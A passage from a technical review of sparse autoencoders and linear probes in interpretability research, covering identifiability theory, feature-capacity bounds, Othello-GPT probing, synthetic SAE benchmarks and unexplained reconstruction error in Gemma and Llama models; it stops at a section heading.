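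Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may not determine which features produced it. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could come from the third feature alone or from the first two together. If only one feature can be active at a time, the ambiguity disappears. More generally, if at most $k$ features are active, two explanations of the same activation differ in at most $2k$ feature values. The activation therefore determines the values if every set of $2k$ or fewer directions is linearly independent. Random directions meet a stronger version of this condition, with high probability, when the number of dimensions is at least on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ for $n$ features.

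When the dictionary is also unknown, classical results summarised by Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that sufficiently sparse and diverse data can still determine it. Diversity matters because if two features always have equal values, the activations contain only the sum of their directions, and no method can separate the two directions.

These results assume that the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They show what the data determine in principle, but don't guarantee that SAE training will find it.

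### Right directions, wrong values

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine what an SAE recovers under idealised conditions. Their SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. They argue that, for certain regular arrangements of overlapping features, latents with exactly the true directions give the lowest possible reconstruction error, though even these latents often have the wrong values.

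In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, but the second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. No readout of this activation alone could distinguish the original feature values from 0.5, 0.2 and 0, because both sets produce the same activation, so the model lost this information before the SAE was applied.

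In another example the loss is partly the SAE's fault. Three features have directions at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_2 = (0.87,\ -0.5), \qquad d_3 = (-0.87,\ -0.5)$$

The three features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which give the activation (0.17, 0.3). Since the three directions add up to zero, subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activation unchanged. The sparsest explanation is therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses the second feature.

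Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as features become extremely rare, because two features are then almost never active at once. Their proof assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. This is restrictive because a space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $2d$ such directions, and many researchers suspect that language models have far more features than that.

They also claim that the true directions are the only optimal solution in this limit if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. That seems to need a further condition. Suppose four features point in both directions along two perpendicular axes. Four latents along those axes reconstruct every activation exactly, but so do four latents rotated by 45°, with two active for each feature. Four such rotated latents would also reconstruct the activations in the triangle example without error, which the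 true directions fail to do. Reconstruction alone can't rule out the rotated solution, but a sparsity penalty would.

### One pass is sometimes too few

The triangle also shows why an SAE's encoder can fail with a good dictionary. An alternative called sparse coding searches for the best latent values separately for each activation, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

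through many small corrections. With a very small $\lambda$ it would find values close to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. An SAE encoder has to produce its answer in one pass, using one fixed set of weights for each latent.

No single set of weights always gives the correct value for the first feature. The correct weights are (0.58, 1) when the second feature is also active, giving 0.58 × 0.17 + 0.3 = 0.4, and (−0.58, 1) when the third is. Suppose an encoder was trained only on cases where the first feature occurs with the second, and learned the weights (0.58, 1). When the first and third features then occur together with values 0.4 and 0.2, the activation is (−0.17, 0.3) and the latent's value is 0.2, half the correct value.

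Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this kind of failure, in which familiar features occur in new combinations. The same geometry affects linear probes. In the triangle, the boundary of the region where the first feature exceeds 0.5 has a corner, but a linear probe's boundary can only be a straight line. A probe trained on one combination of features may be perfectly accurate on that combination and fail on another.

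However, a better encoder alone would not fix SAEs. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse coding, recovery barely improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Sparse coding worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary, so they conclude that learning the dictionary is the main difficulty.

### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from that sum, and it requires many more dimensions.

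Suppose that there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions of the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. For linear decoding within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that the number must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$$

and that $k^2 \log m$ is sufficient.

The sufficient number of dimensions comes from limiting interference between features. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than $e/k$, then $k$ active features can disturb a probe by less than $e$ in total. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so keeping the overlaps this small requires $d$ to grow with $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Ideally, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere,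 but with too few dimensions no table can come close enough. Some probe must then respond noticeably to at least $2k$ wrong features. At least half of these responses have the same sign, so activating $k$ of those features together produces too large an error.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical transformer has around 4,096. These estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. They also depend heavily on $k$, the number of active features. With 10 active features, the same formulas give about 115 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 500 for linear recovery, both well below 4,096.

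The bound is also worst-case, since it requires every probe to work on every combination of $k$ features. If the overlaps have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical interference grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Linear probes could therefore work well on most inputs in a model that violates the bound, and fail on combinations whose overlaps add up.

For yes-or-no features, the bound still holds if each probe has a bias and an activation function such as ReLU. Each latent in a ReLU SAE has an encoder of this form, so the limit should also apply to SAE encoders, as well as to a single neuron in the model's next layer. This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger decoding algorithm could find features that the model can't access. But several layers together might carry out a decoding that one layer can't.

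One encouraging result for the linear representation hypothesis is that, for a fixed $k$, the number of features a layer can store in linearly accessible form grows exponentially with its dimensions. Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that represents it. An SAE's encoder and decoder weights for one latent may therefore differ without either being wrong, and removing a probe's weight direction from an activation may leave much of the feature's own direction. This mismatch requires unusually long vectors, because the reading and representing vectors have to line up when both have lengths close to 1.

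### Why linear readouts work as well as they do

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect linear structure in transformers. Its argument relies on the additive residual stream and two linear steps. Attention layers pass on information through a linear map, and the final layer computes a score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The model uses the same weights in every context, so any feature it passes on through one of these steps has to be in a form that those weights can extract.

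Suppose a linear step reads a feature from the activation $h$ using weights $w$, so its output is $w \cdot h$. Any part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$ has no effect on this output, so the information that matters lies along $w$. This direction is the same whether the text says "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower". If the step has several such outputs, the information lies in the fixed subspace spanned by their weight vectors.

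This explains why a linear probe works for features that the model itself reads linearly. But the theorem assumes the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't show that every feature is. MLP layers are nonlinear and can use properties that no linear probe recovers, such as whether $a$ and $b$ are equal in the two-number example. The theorem's assumptions also leave out the rescaling that GPT-2 and Llama models apply to the residual stream before each of these steps.

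To test the role of the final layer, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. In some training runs the MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe also succeeded. With a linear output layer, the answer would have had to be linearly readable in every run.

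They also predicted that the activation for a word such as "France" would point in the direction of the corresponding feature. In 91.5% of Llama 3 8B's attention heads, the output for a country's name was more similar to outputs for indirect descriptions of that country than to those for other countries. This is good evidence that direct and indirect mentions share structure, but it is weaker than the theoretical claim that the two directions are the same.

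### Computing on encrypted numbers

The RSA cipher illustrates homomorphic encryption, the limiting case that Lampinen and colleagues describe. With a toy key, it encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encrypted form of 8, which is the product of 2 and 4.

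RSA supports only multiplication on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, and each step produces an encrypted version of the correct intermediate result. With a secure key, a linear probe on these encrypted results would find nothing useful. An unrestricted probe could still recover the unencrypted results in principle, since encryption preserves the information.

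The example proves that a system can compute without a readable format, so a failed probe, or an SAE without a matching latent, can't prove on its own that a system doesn't use a property. It isn't evidence that trained networks encrypt anything, and the linear steps in a transformer favor formats that later layers can read with little computation. The modular division experiment is a much milder case, but it involved a network trained in the ordinary way, whose own output layer could use information that a linear probe mostly missed.

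## Experiments in which the features are known in advance

Researchers can count the features that a dictionary misses only if they know the features in advance. They can either train a network on a task whose relevant properties they have chosen, or make artificial activations without a network by adding up known directions. The first method tests how a trained network stores a property, while the second lets researchers know every feature in the activations.

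### An easy and a hard property in the same network

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each property. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the networks were perfectly accurate on both properties for new inputs.

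The researchers then measured the share of the variance in the last layer before the outputs that each property explained, called its reverse $R^2$. In their 2025 perspective, Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy property explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%.

The network's output layer is linear, so both properties must be linearly decodable from this layer, and a probe trained on labels for the hard property should find it. Methods that look for high variance are likely to miss it. When the researchers plotted the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property.

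As in the two-number example, explained variance could be high despite the omission. If a reconstruction lost only the 5% of the variance explained by the hard property, its explained variance would be 0.95, but the output layer would have almost no information about one of its two answers.

Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last layer, so variance in the other dimensions does not affect its behaviour. Looking at single units does not help much, since even units that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one.

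### Why the hard property gets less variance

The order in which the networks learned the two properties partly explains the gap. They learned the easy property almost at once. A linear classifier could read it with at least 98% accuracy even from the last layer of an untrained network. The easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, and grew most while they were learning the hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still accounted for more of the variance.

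A network can also compute a nonlinear property in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, it could compute "exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is on" by combining "at least one is on" with "not both are on", or by combining "only $X$ is on" with "only $Y$ is on".

| $X$, $Y$ | At least one, not both | Only $X$, only $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
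| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first method gives the same intermediate values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second gives the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation turns one method's intermediate values into the other's. A network that uses several such methods at once spreads its computation over many directions, and the final answer explains little of the variance along any of them.

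To allow for this, the researchers gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs its own label and used all the labels as predictors. Any function of the four inputs is linear in these labels, so the regression also captures the intermediate steps. Both causes contribute to the gap, because it stayed large in networks that had learned both properties together but disappeared in networks trained on the hard property first, where in some cases the hard property had a slight lead.

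This check was possible only because the researchers knew which four inputs mattered. With a language model they would have to guess.

Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and they generally persisted under different optimisers and with dropout or weight decay. Properties also took up more variance when they were more common in the training data or when a transformer had to output them earlier. However, some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the bias. These experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in large language models is an open question, although Lampinen and colleagues mention similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

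The easy property was simple to find and did affect the network's behaviour, so they don't conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect and neglects others that matter just as much. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, because a behaviour that no known feature explains is a sign that the analysis has missed something.

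### Othello and the wrong labels

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data did not describe the board. To test whether the model tracked the board anyway, the researchers trained a probe for each square with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

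Nonlinear probes worked well, unlike linear ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives the nonlinear probes' error rate as 26.2% on a network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained one. The model seemed to store the Othello board in a nonlinear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer and the accuracy of a baseline that always picks a square's most likely state at that point in the game.

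| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most likely state | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

Colour depends on ownership and turn in the same way that the product $ab$ depends on $a$ and $b$ in the two-number example. A linear probe can't compute it, because the direction that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next.

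The linear colour probe's 75% score probably has little to do with colour. During a 60-move game, the board fills from 4 discs to 64, so on average about 46% of the squares are empty after a move. A probe that found all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time. Empty squares are easy to find because a square stays empty until it appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could identify them linearly with 98.9% accuracy after the model's first attention layer.

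The failure of the linear colour probe showed only that colour was not linearly decodable. The model could still have represented the board linearly in some other form. The nonlinear probe's success showed that the information was there, but anyone who concluded that "black disc on this square" was one of the model's features would have been wrong. Somebody had to think of the right labels, because no general procedure led to them.

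### How much of the Othello model the board explains

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model used its representation of the board by editing that representation. They added a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer, for example to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had an average of 2.72 wrong or missing moves per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated method based on nonlinear probes had reached 0.12.

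The board probes don't give a complete account of this small model, even though they are almost perfectly accurate and the model uses the information they read. The model also represented which discs the latest move had flipped, which could not be inferred from the board probes' accuracy. Linear probes detected this feature with an F1 score of up to 0.97. Removing the "flipped" direction for a disc changed the predicted moves in the expected way, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

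If the model first works out the board and then the legal moves, probes should be able to read the correct board at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to combine several methods.

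Being able to read the board with a probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller Othello models. Linear probes read the board from the first layer of a one-layer model about as well as from the first layer of larger models, but editing the one-layer model's board representation did not change its moves in the expected way. Even the smallest model, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. A model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the full-sized model did.

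### Sparse autoencoders on board games

Board games also let researchers test SAEs against a list of properties the model needs. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello and looked for latents that matched properties such as "there is a knight on F3".

They used two scores. Their version of coverage measures how well a single latent, counted as on above some threshold, can classify each property. Board reconstruction allows several latents per property. It first selects latents that are reliable signs of the property, meaning that the property is present at least 95% of the time when they are active. It then predicts the property on new games whenever any of the selected latents is active. Shi and colleagues give the best results for chess:

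| Readout | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs clearly found information that the model had learned, but less than the activations represented linearly. The gap between their two scores probably comes from latents that are too specific. For example, one latent might respond to a knight on F3 in the opening and another to the same knight later in the game. Together they cover the property "knight on F3", but neither is a good classifier for it alone, so the dictionary would have no single latent that represents it.

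The comparison with probes matters because a low SAE score could also mean that the model doesn't represent the property. For 6 of 15 strategic concepts in chess, the probes' F1 scores were below 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on the same concepts. High scores can also be misleading. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was 0.52. Most pieces begin on known squares, and when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Even on a model with random weights, probes scored 0.89 for castling rights, which can partly be inferred from the move number and the notation.

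The list of board-game properties used in these tests is incomplete because people wrote it. A model may well represent something that no chess player has a name for, as the "flipped" feature in Othello suggests. Researchers can therefore count how many of the listed properties an SAE misses, but not how many other features it misses.

### 3,200 planted directions

Artificial activations avoid this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with coefficients that varied around 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the number of features and the sparsity of the data, neither of which researchers would know for a real model.

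The experiment included two architectures besides TopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs get more active latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain the small one, which encourages it to put general concepts in the smallest group.

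In one version of the experiment, each feature appeared in 1 of every 160 activations. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000. The table gives the share of features that each SAE recovered. Shi and colleagues say that a feature counts as recovered if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent, where 1 would mean identical directions.

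| Architecture | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful architectures had an explained variance of about 0.67, although BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. With uneven frequencies, all four reached about 0.71. Explained variance therefore didn't show whether an SAE had recovered 43% of the features or 7%.

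An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features because it has 3,200 directions available in a space of only 100 dimensions. For any given activation, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/3. That direction accounts for about a tenth of the activation's squared length, compared with a hundredth for a direction picked at random, and the SAE can use about 20 directions for each activation. Korznikov and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values reconstruct the activations of real language models well.

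TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the activations contained enough information to determine the dictionary and that an SAE could learn it. The other architectures had the same data and enough latents, so their failures must come from how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't recommend TopK on these grounds, because it had no comparable advantage on real activations.

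### Why rare features disappear

The features that the SAEs recovered with uneven frequencies were almost all among the most frequent ones. The training objective explains why. The planted features are independent and their directions all have length 1, so the total variance of the activations is approximately

$$V \approx \mathbb{E}[c^2]\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{3200})$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $c$ is the value of an active feature. Each feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. The experiment spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it's possible to work out how much each group contributes:

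- The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance.
- The most frequent 43% account for almost 99%.
- The rarest half account for about 0.7%.

An SAE that ignored half of the features would lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. It can reduce its error more by using the latents for mixtures of common features instead. It also has very few examples of the rarest features to learn from. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the other SAEs, but they missed some of the most frequent ones.

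A larger dictionary might help, but the experiment already gave every feature its own latent. A feature can matter a great deal when it occurs and still add almost nothing to the explained variance, as in the earlier example with a rare exception in the second number.

### SynthSAEBench

Random, independent features are a crude model of language. "Poodle" can be present only if "dog" is, and some topics tend to appear together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added this structure to a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are active at a time. Nearly 11,000 of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent can't be active together. Other features are correlated, and their frequencies follow a power law similar to that of words.

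The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the true number of features. As a result, at most a quarter of the planted features can have their own latent. Training to minimize squared error also favors latents that mix several features, because a mixture accounts for more of the variance than any single feature.

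Recovery has two parts, and the benchmark scores them separately. The score for directions pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ and $d_i$ are the directions of a latent and its partner, both of length 1. The firing score is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction is most similar to its own. A latent can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, a latent that has exactly the right direction but is active on only half of the feature's occurrences, and at no other time, has a cosine similarity of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

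Neither MCC nor F1 measures how many of the features the SAE covers. The MCC formula divides by 4,096, the smaller of the latent and feature counts, so an SAE could get a perfect MCC while 12,288 features had no latent. F1 is averaged over latents, so it doesn't penalise missing features. The benchmark also reports how many latents have a different best match, which reveals duplicates.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labels to train a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and the probes' F1 scores averaged 0.974. The two averages cover different sets of features, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows that most of the information the SAEs missed was linearly decodable. A higher L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but produced more false positives.

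The Matryoshka SAEs achieved this with poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while their recovery scores fell, because their more flexible encoder was using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. For most architectures, stronger correlations between features also made reconstruction slightly better and detection slightly worse.

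### How the matching rule changes the result

Percentages of recovered features are hard to compare across papers, because each depends on a rule for deciding what counts as a match. Suppose that features A and B have strongly overlapping directions and that an SAE has two latents with these cosine similarities:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Latent 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

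An SAE's score can depend on how its latents are matched to features. For example, latent 1 might have a similarity of 0.90 to feature A and 0.85 to feature B, while latent 2 has similarities of 0.30 to A and 0.20 to B. If a feature counts as recovered when any latent has a similarity to it above 0.8, the SAE scores 100%, because latent 1 counts for both features. If each latent may match only one feature, the SAE scores 50%. The MCC uses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This pairs latent 1 with B and latent 2 with A, because 0.85 + 0.30 is more than 0.90 + 0.20, and gives an average of 0.575.

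Thresholds and averages also treat near misses differently. A dictionary in which every latent had a similarity of 0.79 to its feature would score 0% with a threshold of 0.8, and 0.79 on average. Averages are also harder to interpret because the similarity expected by chance is above 0. On SynthSAEBench, the average similarity between a planted feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. In the 100-dimensional experiment, it would be around 0.35.

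Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, scoring each feature by its similarity to the closest latent. With 20 active latents, TopK averaged 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. This reverses part of the ranking of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered directions best. The papers used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified the Matryoshka training to keep more latents in use. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so neither paper alone is a sound basis for concluding that one architecture recovers features better than another.

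Even with the benchmark and architecture fixed, the best settings can depend on which of the two kinds of score is used. Shi and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study by Chanin in which directions and firing were most accurate at different values of L0.

### From planted features to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of fixed directions, exactly as the linear representation hypothesis says, so SAEs are tested under the conditions they were designed for. If a method fails here, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model, where the hypothesis may be only partly true. If SAEs show the same problems on this benchmark as on language models, those problems can't be due entirely to features that aren't directions, which defenders of SAEs sometimes blame for disappointing results.

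The argument is sound only if the artificial data are otherwise no harder than real activations, which is doubtful for the 100-dimensional experiment. With 20 random features active, the interference on a simple readout of one feature is typically about 0.44, nearly half the feature's own value. Garg and colleagues' formulas, with the unknown constants set to 1, give about 100 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and almost 700 for linear recovery. The experiment had 100, so no SAE encoder could have read all the feature values reliably, even with a perfect dictionary. But TopK still learned the directions, so the shortage of dimensions alone doesn't explain why the other architectures failed.

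SynthSAEBench is closer to a real model in how much its directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that they overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs on language models, including the advantage of supervised probes and the weak link between how well an SAE reconstructs its input and how good its latents are. This makes it more plausible that failures on the benchmark have the same causes as failures on real models, although different causes could produce the same patterns.

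Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure. TopK's recovery was near-perfect when features were equally frequent but fell to 43% when their frequencies were uneven. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so they can't set these values realistically. Neither experiment includes features that lie along curves or surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate. Recovering every planted feature would show that an SAE can find sparse sums of directions, but researchers would still need to find out how much of a language model's activations has that form.

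## What sparse dictionaries miss in real language models

No one has a full list of a real language model's features, so researchers have to measure a dictionary's omissions indirectly. They can examine the part of each activation an SAE fails to rebuild, look for latents that match concepts the model can demonstrably use, or check whether a larger dictionary contains anything a smaller one lacks. Current dictionaries are incomplete by all three measures, but a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

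### A floor under the reconstruction error

If an SAE reconstructs activations badly only because it has too few latents, its error should approach zero as the dictionary grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the error levels off instead. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and measured the unexplained variance (1 minus the explained variance). For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each input, they fitted the formula

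$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, so it acts as a floor. With 128 active latents the formula gives these values:

| Latents | First term | Floor | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
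| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary in the study. Doubling the number of active latents, $k$, lowers the floor by only about 6%. The formula stops working when $k$ gets close to the number of dimensions, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

SAEs trained in the usual way seem to approach the floor, but it isn't a mathematical limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent per input, by having a separate latent for every possible activation.

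Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect a floor. They suggest it may arise because activations contain structure that SAEs don't capture, or unstructured noise, which no dictionary can summarise efficiently. A dictionary that leaves out only noise may omit nothing the model uses, but missing structure could well affect the model's behaviour.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in this unexplained part, which they call "dark matter". They studied 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released in 2024.

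They first trained linear probes to predict the squared length of the SAE's error $h - \hat{h}$ from the activation $h$. The probes explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size, although they did worse in the first and last few layers. Predictions based only on the token the model was reading, or only on the activation's length, were much worse except in the earliest layers. So how badly an SAE does on a given token depends on what the activation contains, and a linear probe can largely predict it.

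Engels and colleagues then predicted the whole error vector with a linear map. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance, with lower shares for larger dictionaries and higher L0.

A missing latent would cause an error of this kind. Suppose a model's features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an SAE has no latent for the feature with direction $d$ but reconstructs all the others perfectly. The error is then $(d \cdot h)\,d$, which is a linear function of the activation $h$. Other faults cause errors that no linear map can predict exactly. For example, if a latent ignores values below 0.5, the error is $0.4d$ when the feature's value is 0.4 and zero when the value is 0.6.

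Shrinkage explains only part of why SAE error can be predicted linearly. If an SAE returned every activation $h$ at 90% of its length, the error would be $0.1h$, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. Gemma Scope reconstructions are in fact about 10% too short. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

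### Three parts of the missing variance

The linear map $B$ divides the activation into three terms:

$$h = \hat{h} + Bh + r$$

Here $Bh$ is the linearly predictable error and $r$ is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the variance of $r$ stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, but fell when L0 rose. In some other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, though the researchers had fewer SAEs to compare there.

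If the nonlinear error is constant, any improvement from adding latents must come from the linear error. Engels and colleagues therefore call the part of the linear error that would disappear in an infinitely large dictionary "absent features". Their fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some linear error would remain at any size. The following invented numbers show how the division works, as percentages of the total variance:

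| Part | Small dictionary | Larger dictionary | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Remaining linear error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonlinear error | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total unexplained | 30 | 24 | 20 |

In this example, the linear map predicts half of the small dictionary's error (15 of 30) but only 37.5% of the larger one's (9 of 24). This matches the pattern in the real measurements, where the errors of larger dictionaries are harder to predict.

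The label "absent features" is based on extrapolating a curve. Nobody has identified these features, and the division would change if the nonlinear error began to fall in dictionaries larger than those tested.

To see whether the linear and nonlinear errors of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. Latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences fit the idea that the linear error contains more of the missing features, but they are small.

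Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a better one, a sparse coding algorithm called gradient pursuit. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The result is consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that most recovery failures come from the dictionary rather than the encoder.

Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a large SAE's error across tokens by multiplying a small SAE's error by a single constant. Adding latents therefore seems to reduce error broadly rather than mainly in the contexts where the small SAE is worst.

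### What the missing part costs the model

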